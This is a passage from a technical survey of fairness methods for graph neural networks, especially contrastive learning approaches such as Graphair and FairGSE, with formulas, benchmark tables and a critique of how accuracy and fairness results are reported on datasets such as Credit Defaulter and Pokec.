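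FSCL also needs less information than HSCCAF, which has to know the sensitive attribute of everyone in the training graph. This is an advantage on social networks, where few people disclose the attribute. When Park and colleagues kept the attribute for only 5% of the photographs and used a classifier to guess the rest, FSCL+ had a gap of 18.8 points and an accuracy of 78.5%. That gap is far larger than the 6.5 points it had with full information, but smaller than the 30.5 points of the plain contrastive loss.

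### Which pairs to pull together

Experiments on other kinds of data suggest that the choice of positive pairs matters more than the contrastive loss itself. In *FairContrast*, Tayebi, Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues (2025) worked with tables of people, without links between them. They argue that uncorrected contrastive learning can separate people by sensitive attribute. Their method pairs each member of the privileged group who has a favourable label with a random member of the other group who also has one, such as a high-income man with a high-income woman. It pairs everyone else with someone of the same class and group.

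On the census records that Zhao and Gordon also used, a plain neural network had an accuracy of 84.5% and a parity gap of 18.6 points. Supervised contrastive training with cross-group pairs had an accuracy of 84.4% and a gap of 2.6 points. When Tayebi and colleagues kept the same loss but paired each person with a copy whose sensitive attribute was flipped, accuracy was 84.5% and the gap was 16.4 points. Most of the reduction in the gap therefore came from pairing different people from the two groups. This parallels the difference between CAF, which matches real people, and NIFTY, which flips the attribute.

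The accuracy is consistent with the base-rate bound. On these records, a gap of 2.6 points requires the two groups' error rates to sum to at least 17 points. Zhao and Gordon's networks had a similar overall error rate, and their group error rates already summed to well over 17 points.

If cross-group pairs are the useful ones, the case for SCCAF looks different from the one Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues made. They added the contrastive loss to include pairs alike in both class and group, which CAF leaves out. But the contrastive loss treats all pairs of the same class equally, and the invariance loss adds a pull between the groups, so together they give cross-group pairs more weight than pairs within a group.

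In *SpurCon*, Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026) set such weights directly for medical images. The unwanted cue is an object, such as a tube in a chest X-ray, that often appears alongside a disease without being a sign of it. Two images of the same patient with the same diagnosis get a weight of 4 if only one shows the cue and 2 if both or neither do. Images that share only the diagnosis get a weight of 1. Nadir and colleagues judge a classifier by its lowest accuracy on any combination of diagnosis and cue.

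| Method | Chest X-rays, worst combination | Chest X-rays, average | Bird photographs, worst combination | Bird photographs, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 35.6% | 63.9% | 58.1% | 89.0% |
| Plain classifier, rare combinations weighted up | 71.0% | 80.0% | 79.4% | 88.6% |
| Weighted contrastive loss | 73.0% | 80.7% | 87.1% | 94.5% |

On the bird photographs, where the background is the unwanted cue, the weighted contrastive loss did much better than both simpler methods. On the X-rays, giving the rare combinations more weight in an ordinary classifier produced almost all of the gain, and Nadir and colleagues used the same reweighting for their own final classifier there. An earlier contrastive method reached only 50.8% on the worst combination. A fair test of the contrastive loss in graph networks would include an ordinary classifier as a baseline, with the four combinations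 of label and group weighted equally and no contrastive term.

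## Contrastive learning between altered copies of a graph

Self-supervised contrastive learning needs no class labels, unlike the supervised contrastive loss in SCCAF and HSCCAF, which relies on labels, some of them pseudo-labels. The method makes two altered copies of the graph, for example by deleting some links and setting some features to zero. It then trains the network to give each person similar representations in both copies, and representations that differ from everyone else's. Researchers either train a simple classifier on the finished representations or combine the contrastive loss with an ordinary prediction loss from the start.

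### What the loss preserves

Köse and Shen (2021), in *Fairness-Aware Node Representation Learning*, use the loss from GRACE, a method that alters both copies at random and has no fairness component. For person $i$ it is

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{s(h_i, h'_i)/\tau}}{e^{s(h_i, h'_i)/\tau} + \sum_{k \neq i} e^{s(h_i, h'_k)/\tau} + \sum_{k \neq i} e^{s(h_i, h_k)/\tau}}$$

where $h_i$ and $h'_i$ are the person's representations in the first and second copy, $s$ is their cosine similarity after a small extra network has transformed them, and $\tau$ is the temperature. The only positive is the same person in the other copy. The negatives are all other people in both copies. The total loss averages $\ell_i$ over everyone, using each copy in turn as the anchor.

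To see how this affects group information, consider a network of 100 people, 50 in each group, and a temperature of 0.5. If everyone has the same representation, the loss is 5.3. If the representation contains only the group, similarity is 1 within a group and −1 between groups. The loss then falls to 4.6 when both copies reveal everyone's group, because the group rules out half of the wrong candidates. When the second copy assigns people to groups at random, the loss averages 6.6, because half of the people no longer resemble their own copy. In that case, a representation that ignores the group has a lower loss.

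Ling, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fair Graph Representations via Automated Data Augmentations*, state the general principle as a bound:

$$-L_{con} \le I(G; G')$$

Here $L_{con}$ is the contrastive loss and $I(G; G')$ is the mutual information between the two copies, or how much one reveals about the other. The network computes its representations from the copies, so the representations cannot share more information than the copies do. The bound as printed is uninformative because it always holds, since neither the loss nor mutual information can be negative. The standard form adds $\log n$ to the left side, where $n$ is the number of people. A loss of zero would mean that each representation can be matched to its partner among $n$ candidates, which requires $\log n$ of shared information.

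Any information that both copies contain and that helps tell people apart lowers the contrastive loss, whether it predicts the label, the group or neither. So a label-free contrastive loss does not by itself push predictions toward fairness. If both copies contain information about group membership, training preserves it. To prevent this, the alterations have to disturb the group information while leaving the label information intact, which is difficult when the same links and features carry both.

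(Label-free contrastive training does seem to reduce another kind of unfairness. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncovering the Structural Fairness in Graph Contrastive Learning*, found that it narrows the gap in accuracy between nodes with few links and nodes with many. That gap has nothing to do with a sensitive attribute.)

### Masking features and deleting links by group

Köse and Shen's 2021 paper was an early attempt to choose the alterations with group fairness in mind. The first alteration masks features that are correlated with the sensitive attribute. Feature $i$ survives in a copy with probability

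$$p_i\,(1 - p^{(f)})$$

where $p^{(f)}$ is a base masking rate and $p_i$ is the p-value of the feature's correlation with the attribute, which is small when the correlation is unlikely to be chance. With a base rate of 30%, a feature with a p-value of 0.6 survives 42% of the time, and one with a p-value of 0.01 survives 0.7% of the time. Köse and Shen prove that the expected total correlation between features and attribute is then no higher than under uniform masking at the same average rate. The proof covers the features before message passing, though, and averaging over neighbours can make a harmless feature reveal the group.

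The p-value of a given correlation also shrinks as the sample grows. The version of Pokec-z in these experiments has 7,659 people, so a correlation of only 0.03 has a p-value of about 0.009. The rule therefore deletes nearly every feature even slightly related to region, however useful it is for predicting the label.

The second alteration deletes links. In the basic version, links between groups survive with probability $p$ and links within groups with probability $p\,|E_d|/|E_s|$, where $|E_d|$ and $|E_s|$ are the numbers of links between and within groups. In a network with seven links within groups and three between, setting $p$ to 90% gives each link within groups a 39% chance of surviving, so each copy has an average of 2.7 links of each type. Pokec has such a small share of links between groups that this rule would delete almost all links within groups, so Köse and Shen cap the deletion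 probability.

They also tried several variants. One deletes more links from triangles of friends who all belong to the same group, and another spares people with few links. The variant closest to the argument about shared information deletes mostly links within groups from one copy and mostly links between groups from the other. A person's representation in the first copy, based largely on neighbours from the other group, then has to match their representation in the second, based largely on neighbours from their own.

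The table shows averages over three random splits. GCA is a contrastive method that alters the graph based on how central its nodes are, without regard to fairness. The rows for link deletion use the triangle rule.

| Method | Accuracy, Pokec-z | Parity gap, Pokec-z | Accuracy, Pokec-n | Parity gap, Pokec-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE (random alterations) | 66.0% | 5.4 | 66.2% | 6.5 |
| GCA | 66.3% | 7.2 | 66.4% | 6.5 |
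| NIFTY, label-free part only | 65.6% | 4.5 | 64.8% | 4.5 |
| Feature masking | 63.6% | 3.4 | 64.3% | 2.3 |
| Link deletion | 65.7% | 2.5 | 66.0% | 4.3 |
| Masking and deletion | 66.1% | 2.9 | 66.0% | 3.5 |

Masking alone lowered accuracy by about two points, which fits the problem with p-values. Deleting links as well brought accuracy back to GRACE's level, and the parity gap was still about half of GRACE's. It is not obvious why a second alteration should restore accuracy.

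Köse and Shen conclude that adaptive alterations designed only for accuracy make fairness worse, but their evidence is thin. GCA's parity gap was 1.8 points wider than GRACE's on Pokec-z, where the standard deviations were 2.0 and 2.8, and the two were level on Pokec-n. GCA's equal opportunity gap was wider on both datasets, by 1.4 points on Pokec-z and 0.6 on Pokec-n. Ling and colleagues later found that GCA's parity gap was much wider than GRACE's on NBA (18.1 against 7.5) but narrower on the full Pokec-n graph (7.9 against 10.8). An alteration chosen without regard to the group can apparently hide group membership or expose it, depending on the dataset.

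### Learning which alterations to make

Rules like these assume that the researcher knows in advance what makes a graph unfair. Graphair, the method of Ling and colleagues, learns the alterations from the data. A graph network reads the original graph and produces two sets of probabilities, one for a link between each pair of people and one for keeping each feature of each person. Sampling from them gives an altered graph, which can have new links as well as missing ones. Three objectives train this alteration model:

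$$\min_{f,\,g}\; \max_{k}\;\; \alpha L_{adv} + \beta L_{con} + \gamma L_{rec}$$

where $g$ is the alteration model, $f$ is the network that produces the representations, and $k$ is an adversary that predicts everyone's group from the altered graph. $L_{adv}$ measures the adversary's success, $L_{con}$ is the contrastive loss between the original and the altered graph, and $L_{rec}$ penalises differences between the two graphs directly.

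The adversary alone would produce a useless result. If the alteration model links everyone to everyone and sets all features to zero, nobody can guess a person's group, but the graph holds no other information about that person either. The contrastive loss rules this out because everyone in such a graph looks the same, so the network could not match people to their originals. Graphair uses this loss to keep the altered graph informative while the adversary pushes it towards fairness.

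Ling and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the parity gap that depends on the adversary's loss, but the bound is loose. With two groups of equal size and predicted probabilities between 0.7% and 99.3%, it allows a gap of 72 percentage points even when the adversary can only guess.

They trained every method without labels, then trained a classifier on the small share of people who had labels. FairAug is Köse and Shen's 2022 successor to the method above.

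| Method | Accuracy, NBA | Parity gap, NBA | Accuracy, Pokec-z | Parity gap, Pokec-z | Accuracy, Pokec-n | Parity gap, Pokec-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 70.1% | 7.5 | 68.3% | 6.4 | 67.8% | 10.8 |
| FairAug | 66.4% | 5.0 | 69.2% | 5.3 | 68.6% | 5.1 |
| Graphair | 69.4% | 2.6 | 68.2% | 2.1 | 67.4% | 2.0 |
| Graphair, features only | 66.7% | 4.4 | 69.3% | 5.8 | 68.6% | 3.3 |
| Graphair, links only | 69.4% | 5.0 | 67.0% | 2.3 | 66.6% | 2.4 |

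Graphair's parity gap was at least two thirds smaller than GRACE's, and its accuracy was less than a point lower. It also had the best trade-off curves of the fair methods compared. The last two rows suggest that the trade-off on Pokec comes from altering the links. Altering them as well as the features narrowed the gap but lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on both graphs, as one would expect if friendships carry information about both region and working field. Liu and colleagues criticise causal methods that alter only the links or only the features for producing representations that predict poorly. Graphair's ablation does not support extending that criticism to contrastive methods on Pokec, where altering only the features gave the highest accuracy.

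*Reproducibility Study Of Learning Fair Graph Representations Via Automated Data Augmentations* (2024) found Graphair fairer on Pokec than Ling and colleagues had reported, but 1.7 to 3 points less accurate. If GRACE's published accuracy is right, Graphair's accuracy on Pokec is about two to three points below GRACE's, rather than less than half a point below. The replication confirmed that leaving the links unaltered raises both accuracy and bias.

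Ling and colleagues' largest experiment, on a synthetic network of a million people, shows how a contrastive loss can preserve information about the group. A person's label depends on one feature, with 20% of labels flipped at random, so a classifier that uses this feature is right 80% of the time. Each person has about 500 neighbours in their own group and 50 in the other. Averaging over these neighbours nearly erases the person's own feature and leaves a clear signal of the group. GRACE's representations gave 60.4% accuracy, barely above the 58% from accepting everyone, and a parity gap of 47 points, three times the difference in base rates. Graphair had the same accuracy and a gap of 15.6 points. Hiding the group did not lower accuracy here, but Graphair did not recover the label information either.

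None of these experiments isolates the effect of the contrastive loss. Ling and colleagues could not set its weight $\beta$ to zero, because nothing else would train the representations. When they varied the weight from 0.1 to 10, fairness and accuracy traded off against each other.

### Copies with the attribute changed

NIFTY and GEAR use counterfactual copies. Both train one network until its representations of the original and the copy agree, which the survey *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (2023) describes as a common approach. A perfect counterfactual copy is an even stronger alteration than a random one. In the network of 100 people, a representation that contains only the group has a loss of 8.6 if the second copy flips everyone's group and 6.6 if it assigns groups at random.

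The main difference between this approach and a full contrastive loss is that the contrastive loss also pushes the representations of different people apart. This prevents the network from making the two versions agree perfectly by giving everyone the same representation. In NIFTY and GEAR, only the prediction loss, which needs labels, prevents that. *Contrastive Learning for Fair Graph Representations Via Counterfactual Graph Augmentation* (2024) combines counterfactual copies with a contrastive loss and adversarial training.

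The push has a drawback if the counterfactual is incomplete. Suppose a copy changes a Pokec user's region but keeps the same friends. Since 95% of friendships are within a region, both copies still reveal the region through the friends, and the contrastive loss encourages the model to keep it. That may be why the label-free part of NIFTY, which flips the attribute and changes little else, had a parity gap of 6.5 points on Pokec-n in Ling and colleagues' experiments, compared with 2.0 for Graphair. The remedy is a more complete copy. *Counterfactual Fairness on Graphs* (Ling and colleagues, 2025) estimates a causal model of the network, including hidden common causes, and generates whole counterfactual graphs from it. Its training step only requires a classifier's predictions to be consistent across these graphs.

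### FairGSE and the slowly changing reference graph

*FairGSE*, published at the AAAI conference in 2026, is a recent method in which the fairness step and the contrastive loss are separate terms. The fairness step gives every existing link a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to maximise the structural entropy of the graph:

$$H = -\sum_s \frac{V_s}{V} \sum_{v \in s} \frac{d_v}{V_s} \log_2 \frac{d_v}{V_s} \;-\; \sum_s \frac{g_s}{V} \log_2 \frac{V_s}{V}$$

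where $d_v$ is the total weight of person $v$'s links, $V_s$ is the sum of these totals over group $s$, $V$ is the sum over everyone, and $g_s$ is the weight of the links between group $s$ and the other group. The first part is large when the members of a group have similar totals, and the second when much of the weight lies on links between groups.

The six-person example from the background section has three friends in each group and one friendship between the groups, which gives an entropy of 1.70. If all links within groups get the same weight, the entropy peaks at 1.77 when that weight is about a quarter. The friendship between the groups then has 40% of the total weight instead of 14%. Lowering the weight further reduces the entropy, because the two people who share that friendship start to dominate their groups.

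*FairGSE* includes a proof that both fairness gaps are at most $\sqrt{2(H^{max} - H)}$, where $H^{max}$ is $\log_2 n$ plus the entropy of the group sizes. Because $H$ can never exceed $\log_2 n$, this bound is at least 93 points on Credit Defaulter and always above 100 on both Pokec graphs, so the evidence for the method comes from its experiments.

Reweighting the links can damage the graph. Every training step changes all the weights, which makes it hard to train the network, and the weights can drift far from the original links, which carry information about the label. *FairGSE* therefore adds a contrastive loss between the reweighted graph and a reference graph that starts as the original. One network processes both, and the loss pulls each person's two representations together and pushes them away from other people's. The intended objective is

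$$L = L_{task} + \lambda_1 L_{cont} - \lambda_2 H$$

with weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. (The printed formulas have some signs reversed and, taken literally, would reward low entropy.)

A reference that never changed would pass on its own bias. If the original graph reveals people's groups, the contrastive loss keeps pulling the reweighted graph's representations back towards ones that reveal them too, and undoes part of what the reweighting achieved. The reference therefore moves slowly towards the reweighted graph. In each round of training, its matrix of link weights becomes

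$$A^{ref} \leftarrow 0.9999\, A^{ref} + 0.0001\, A^{new}$$

where $A^{new}$ holds the current learned weights. If the reweighting holds a link at 0.2, its weight in the reference falls from 1 to 0.92 after 1,000 rounds.

The classifier predicts from the reference graph, so it still works with links close to the original ones. The reweighted graph affects the predictions mostly indirectly, because the contrastive loss trains the shared network to produce similar representations from both graphs. The loss therefore both keeps the reweighted graph close to the original and carries its fairness over to the predictions, and these two effects are hard to separate.

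On Credit Defaulter, the parity gap fell from 14.6 points with a plain GCN to 5.1, while AUC was nearly the same (74.1 and 74.5) and accuracy fell from 75.7% to 75.1%. On the two Pokec graphs, where the GCN's parity gaps were about two points, the gaps shrank to about one point and AUC rose by more than two.

The ablation covers three reduced versions of the method, with results shown only as bar charts. Without the contrastive loss, the method had smaller fairness gaps and a lower false positive rate than a plain GCN, but training was less stable and the overall trade-off was worse than with the full method. With the contrastive loss but with random alterations in place of the reweighting, the gaps were still fairly small, but the false positive rate on Credit Defaulter was much higher. So a contrastive loss does not stop a network from becoming fair by accepting nearly everyone. The third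 version, which kept the reference graph fixed, performed about as well as the full method overall but was noticeably less fair on Credit Defaulter, as expected from the argument about inherited bias.

*FairGSE* also varies the contrastive weight $\lambda_1$ from 0.1 to 1 on Credit Defaulter. Larger weights generally made the predictions fairer, which makes sense if the loss carries fairness over from the reweighted graph. But as the weight kept growing, the false positive rate rose, which the paper attributes to the pull of the reference graph. The best compromise was 0.5. For the entropy term, the smallest weights gave the best trade-off.

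These results support a modest role for the contrastive term in limiting the damage done by another fairness step, which is the reweighting in *FairGSE* and the adversary in Graphair. Neither experiment shows that the term has to be contrastive. Graphair also directly penalizes differences between the graphs, without using positive or negative pairs, and adding this penalty improved both accuracy and fairness in Ling and colleagues' experiments. A useful test would replace the contrastive loss in *FairGSE* with a similar penalty, which is possible because the classification loss already trains the network.

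## Whether the reported scores show real accuracy and fairness

A model that accepts everyone has no fairness gaps, and on Credit Defaulter, where 78% of labels are positive, it is also 78% accurate. Some published fairness methods accept nearly everyone.

### Accepting nearly everyone

*FairGSE* compares nine graph networks on Credit Defaulter and reports their false positive rates, which most papers omit. The table leaves out one of the nine, FairINV, because its accuracy varied by 19 points between runs. EDITS changes the features and links before training, DAB-GNN separates several kinds of bias in the representations and then removes them, and FairGP adapts the transformer architecture to graphs. The last column is computed from the published figures and the label counts of Qian and colleagues, who list 23,364 positives among 30,000 people.

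| Method | Accuracy | AUC | Parity gap | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GCN | 75.7% | 74.1 | 14.6 | 46.0% | 68% |
| FairGNN | 73.4% | 70.3 | 8.6 | 46.5% | 66% |
| EDITS | 73.4% | 71.6 | 11.5 | 42.7% | 68% |
| DAB-GNN | 77.0% | 62.2 | 1.6 | 78.4% | 57% |
| FairGP | 78.0% | 64.2 | 0.7 | 84.7% | 56% |
| FairVGNN | 70.8% | 70.8 | 3.1 | 90.7% | 54% |
| FairSIN | 77.9% | 72.0 | 0.5 | 99.8% | 50% |
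| FairGSE | 75.1% | 74.5 | 5.1 | 41.5% | 69% |
| Accepting everyone | 77.9% | any | 0 | 100% | 50% |

By accuracy and parity gap, FairSIN looks much better than the plain GCN. But it accepted 99.8% of the people it should have rejected, so its decisions were almost the same as accepting everyone. The four methods with the smallest parity gaps also have the four highest false positive rates. (FairVGNN's published accuracy and AUC are identical, including their standard deviations, so one of them is probably a copying error. Its F1 score and false positive rate imply an accuracy of about 78%.)

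FairSIN's scores still rank people reasonably well (AUC 72.0), but nearly all the scores are above 0.5. A higher threshold would turn them into useful decisions, though the parity gap at that threshold could be much larger than 0.5 points.

The shortcut depends on unbalanced labels. On Pokec-n, where 51% of labels are positive, FairSIN's false positive rate was 23.9%, slightly below the plain GCN's 27.1%.

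*FairGSE* also includes a theorem that gives an upper bound on the false positive rate using only the structure of the graph and the share of negative labels. A classifier that accepts everyone has a false positive rate of 100% on any graph, so any correct bound of this kind must be at least 100%, which makes it useless. The experiments are better evidence. On Credit Defaulter, FairGSE narrowed the parity gap without losing balanced accuracy. Its false positive rate was also 4.5 points lower than the GCN's, but the GCN's rate varied by 11 points between runs.

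### What a positive label means on Credit Defaulter

*FairGSE* is inconsistent about whether a positive label means default or good credit. It interprets FairSIN's result in the introduction as labelling nearly all customers as defaulters, and it describes the task in the appendix as predicting default. But it also warns in the introduction that a high false positive rate means judging people with poor credit to be reliable, which makes sense only if a positive label means good credit.

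The second reading is almost certainly right, because a lender could hardly survive if 78% of its customers defaulted. A false positive is then a customer who defaults after the model predicted that they would pay. FairSIN approved nearly everyone, which doesn't harm reliable customers but doesn't help a lender screen applicants. With the labels reversed, the same behaviour would mean refusing nearly everyone, and the fairness gaps would also be small.

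### The F1 score of accepting everyone

Many papers report F1 instead of the false positive rate. If a share $p$ of people have a positive label, a model that accepts everyone has a recall of 1 and a precision of $p$, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot p \cdot 1}{p + 1} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

Qian and colleagues count 700 positives among the 1,000 people in German Credit, so labeling everyone positive gives an F1 of 82.4%. The same approach gives 87.6% on Credit Defaulter but only 55% on Bail, where 38% of labels are positive. The F1 scores above 80% that many methods report on Bail must therefore reflect some real skill.

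| Method | Dataset | Published F1 | F1 of accepting everyone | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairSIN | Credit Defaulter | 87.6 | 87.6 | 99.8% |
| FairVGNN | Credit Defaulter | 87.6 | 87.6 | 90.7% |
| SCCAF | Credit Defaulter | 86.8 | 87.6 | not reported |
| Plain GCN | Credit Defaulter | 84.0 | 87.6 | 46.0% |
| SCCAF | German Credit | 82.4 | 82.4 | not reported |
| DAB-GNN | Pokec-n | 67.6 | about 67.5 | 32.5% |

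The plain GCN has the lowest F1 of the four methods on Credit Defaulter, although it is much better than FairSIN at telling good risks from bad ones.

The result for SCCAF is harder to interpret. Tavassoli Kejani and colleagues report an F1 of 82.38 on German Credit, almost the same as the 82.35 from accepting everyone, with a standard deviation of only 0.11 over five splits. If the test set has 250 people, rejecting one person instead of accepting everyone changes F1 by 0.2 or 0.3 points, so the small standard deviation also fits a model that accepts nearly everyone. But SCCAF can't have accepted everyone in every split, because its average parity gap was 2.4 points rather than zero. Its AUC of 66.1 also shows that its scores contain some information about the label.

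An F1 score that matches the formula could therefore come from near-trivial predictions, but the match doesn't prove that it does. DAB-GNN's F1 on Pokec-n also equals what accepting everyone would give, but its false positive rate of 32.5% and accuracy of 68.1% show that it was making real distinctions. The same two figures would show whether SCCAF does too, but the paper reports neither. HSCCAF's balanced accuracy of 60.0% on German Credit rules out trivial predictions for that method, though it is not a strong result.

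### A network that ignores the links

Qian and colleagues compared graph neural networks with a features-only network on the real graphs and on the three datasets whose links join people with similar records.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | AUC | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Features only | 71.4% | 72.5 | 7.3 |
| German Credit | GCN | 71.5% | 73.8 | 36.7 |
| German Credit | FairGNN | 69.8% | 62.5 | 1.8 |
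| German Credit | NIFTY | 70.4% | 69.3 | 4.8 |
| Bail | Features only | 88.1% | 90.7 | 0.8 |
| Bail | GCN | 84.5% | 88.8 | 7.4 |
| Bail | FairGNN | 84.5% | 89.1 | 7.3 |
| Bail | NIFTY | 77.7% | 81.3 | 5.0 |
| Credit Defaulter | Features only | 76.9% | 71.4 | 2.3 |
| Credit Defaulter | GCN | 73.6% | 67.6 | 11.5 |
| Credit Defaulter | FairGNN | 73.4% | 69.0 | 4.4 |
| Credit Defaulter | NIFTY | 73.5% | 68.9 | 8.6 |

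Qian and colleagues conclude that the features-only network beats the fair graph networks on every measure. That is too strong for German Credit, where both fair methods had smaller parity gaps. The result on Bail is the most convincing, because the features-only network was more accurate and had almost no parity gap. It could not have done this by accepting everyone, since most labels in Bail are negative. Averaging over links based on similarity can blur the differences between people.

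The result on Credit Defaulter means much less than it seems to, because the features-only network appears to have accepted everyone in four of its five runs. Its parity gap averaged 2.26 points, with a standard deviation of 4.51. Five non-negative numbers can have a standard deviation of twice their mean only if four of them are zero (using the formula that divides by five). If four runs accepted everyone, with an accuracy of 77.88%, and the fifth had an accuracy of 73.03%, the mean accuracy and its standard deviation would be 76.91 and 1.94, exactly the published figures. The published F1 scores fit the same pattern.

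In the fifth run, the parity gap must have been about 11.3 points. That was the only run in which the features-only network distinguished between people, and its accuracy and gap were about the same as the GCN's. The features-only network's average gap is small because it accepted everyone in the other four runs.

### Choosing the final model

A network's accuracy and fairness change with each round of training, and researchers keep the version from one round. Qian and colleagues trained NIFTY on German Credit and applied three rules for choosing that round.

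| Rule for choosing the final model | Accuracy | AUC | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fairness gaps among rounds above set levels of accuracy and AUC | 69.2% | 62.0 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Lowest validation loss | 69.2% | 64.8 | 8.2 | 4.6 |
| Highest validation AUC | 61.6% | 64.3 | 5.6 | 1.0 |

The parity gap varies by a factor of three across the three rows, even though the method and dataset are the same. Papers often report differences of that size between methods as their main result. Qian and colleagues also found that the original NIFTY experiments chose NIFTY's final model by the lowest validation loss and FairGNN's by the highest validation AUC, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the method from the effect of the selection rule.

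The rule for choosing the final model can even select a useless one. When Qian and colleagues chose FairGNN's final model on NBA by validation AUC, the test AUC was 79.8, the highest that any rule gave on that dataset. But the network rejected every player, so F1 and both gaps were 0. Unlike accepting everyone, rejecting everyone would not show up in the false positive rate, which is also 0.

Qian and colleagues propose a single rule for all methods to make comparisons consistent. It keeps the rounds in which accuracy, AUC and F1 on the validation data are all close to their best values (at least 90% of the best value, in the loosest version), then picks the one with the smallest sum of gaps. This is better than using a different rule for each method, but on Credit Defaulter it favours accepting everyone. A round in which the network accepts everyone has high accuracy, nearly the highest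 possible F1 and no gaps, so the rule picks it as long as its AUC is also high enough. This is probably why the network accepted everyone in four of the five features-only runs.

Other ways of combining accuracy and fairness into one number have the same weakness. Sasaki (2025), in *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs*, uses a stopping rule that adds accuracy and F1 and subtracts half the sum of the two gaps. *Geometrical fairness in graph neural networks* summarises each model by its distance from a perfect one, with 100% accuracy and no parity gap. The HSCCAF experiments used balanced accuracy in place of accuracy and F1. Applied to the results on Credit Defaulter from *FairGSE*, the three scores are:

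| Score | Plain GCN | FairGSE | Accepting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy plus F1, minus half the gaps (higher is better) | 146 | 154 | 165 |
| Distance from a perfect model (lower is better) | 28 | 25 | 22 |
| Balanced accuracy plus 100, minus half the gaps (higher is better) | 154 | 165 | 150 |

The first two scores rank accepting everyone above both networks. Only the score based on balanced accuracy ranks it last.

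Sasaki's benchmark crosses eight methods (one of them plain training) with four types of graph network and three stopping rules, for 96 combinations on nine graphs. The network type, the stopping rule and the fairness method all had a large effect on the results. Sasaki also found that fairness methods often improved accuracy at the expense of fairness on several graphs.

### Datasets with more informative links

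If the links add no information about the label, a graph network gains no accuracy from them that a fairness constraint could take away. Qian and colleagues therefore built seven new datasets in which the links help prediction but also widen the fairness gaps. Two are synthetic networks of 5,000 people. Three are versions of German Credit, Bail and Credit Defaulter with some links added or removed. The last two, Sport and Occupation, come from Twitter. Sport has 3,508 basketball and baseball players, labeled by sport, with race as the sensitive attribute. Occupation has 6,951 people in computer science or psychology, labeled by field, with gender as the sensitive attribute. Each cell below gives accuracy, then the parity gap.

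| Dataset | Features only | GCN | FairGNN | NIFTY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic 1 | 78.8%, 1.8 | 87.0%, 11.0 | 85.1%, 1.8 | 80.2%, 15.8 |
| Synthetic 2 | 71.0%, 10.5 | 79.0%, 22.0 | 74.7%, 1.2 | 73.1%, 31.9 |
| New German | 71.4%, 7.3 | 82.1%, 24.5 | 77.5%, 18.9 | 74.4%, 4.3 |
| New Bail | 88.1%, 0.8 | 92.2%, 10.0 | 91.6%, 9.3 | 80.5%, 5.4 |
| New Credit | 76.9%, 2.3 | 82.6%, 16.9 | 79.0%, 6.8 | 75.7%, 6.9 |
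| Sport | 66.9%, 30.4 | 95.2%, 81.1 | 94.5%, 78.5 | 89.0%, 70.2 |
| Occupation | 78.6%, 21.4 | 81.7%, 25.2 | 80.9%, 22.8 | 78.1%, 20.9 |

FairGNN was less accurate than the GCN on all seven datasets, by 0.6 to 4.6 points, though it was always more accurate than the features-only network. NIFTY lost 3.6 to 11.7 points and widened the parity gap on both synthetic networks. So when the links were informative and every model was selected by the same rule, fairness training always lowered accuracy. On the first synthetic network, the groups' base rates differ by less than a point, so the minimum error under Zhao and Gordon's bound is close to zero. FairGNN's loss of 1.9 points there must come from its training, or from equalizing the acceptance rates of an imperfect model.

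The three edited datasets are artificial because Qian and colleagues used the true labels to choose which links to add and remove, apparently including the labels of people in the test set. In Credit Defaulter, they removed most of the links between people in the larger age group who had different labels. (The text gives the number as 30,000, but the published counts imply 300,000.) The remaining links were much more informative about the labels, and the GCN's AUC rose from 67.6 to 91.5. HSCCAF removes the same type of link, but it has to guess most of the labels first. These datasets show how a method handles informative links, but part of the gain from using the links comes from the editing.

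The Twitter datasets have real links, but statistical parity is a strange goal for Sport because, by the published counts, 92% of one racial group and 7% of the other have the positive label. A perfect predictor would have a parity gap of 85 points, so the GCN's gap of 81 mostly reflects accurate prediction. Bringing the gap to zero would require the two groups' error rates to sum to at least 85 points. The equal opportunity gap is a better measure of fairness here. FairGNN narrowed it from 3.5 points to 2.2 and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, but both changes are within the variation between runs.

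Differences in base rates also help explain part of Sasaki's main result. Sasaki built three graphs of people from the knowledge bases YAGO, DBpedia and Wikidata, with family ties and other relationships as links, and found clearer trade-offs between accuracy and fairness on them than on the usual datasets. In the Wikidata graph, the label is whether someone is a politician and the sensitive attribute is gender. Of the people with a known label, 77% of the men and 21% of the women are politicians, so equal acceptance rates would require error rates for men and women that sum to at least 56 percentage points. In the YAGO graph, the base rates differ by only two points, so the trade-off there must have some other cause. On Bail and the full Pokec graphs, Sasaki found instead that more accurate models also tended to be fairer.

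### Weak baselines

Dong and colleagues compared ten fairness methods on seven datasets. Seven of the methods aim for fairness between groups, and three aim to treat similar individuals alike. On six of the datasets, at least one group-fairness method had a higher AUC than the plain graph network. They conclude that improving fairness does not necessarily lower predictive performance.

That conclusion depends on how good the plain network was. Its AUC on Pokec-z was 64.2, lower than the 66.5 of DeepWalk, which uses the links but not people's features. In other studies, a plain GCN has an AUC of about 75 on the same dataset.

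| Dataset | Source | Plain network | FairGNN | FairVGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | Dong and colleagues | 64.2 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| Pokec-z | Qian and colleagues | 74.9 | 70.7 | not tested |
| Pokec-z | *FairGSE* | 75.8 | 77.4 | 72.6 |
| Pokec-n | Dong and colleagues | 67.1 | 68.5 | 70.1 |
| Pokec-n | Qian and colleagues | 74.9 | 70.4 | not tested |
| Pokec-n | *FairGSE* | 75.2 | 76.3 | 75.2 |
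| Credit Defaulter | Dong and colleagues | 62.6 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| Credit Defaulter | Qian and colleagues | 67.6 | 69.0 | not tested |
| Credit Defaulter | *FairGSE* | 74.1 | 70.3 | 70.8 |

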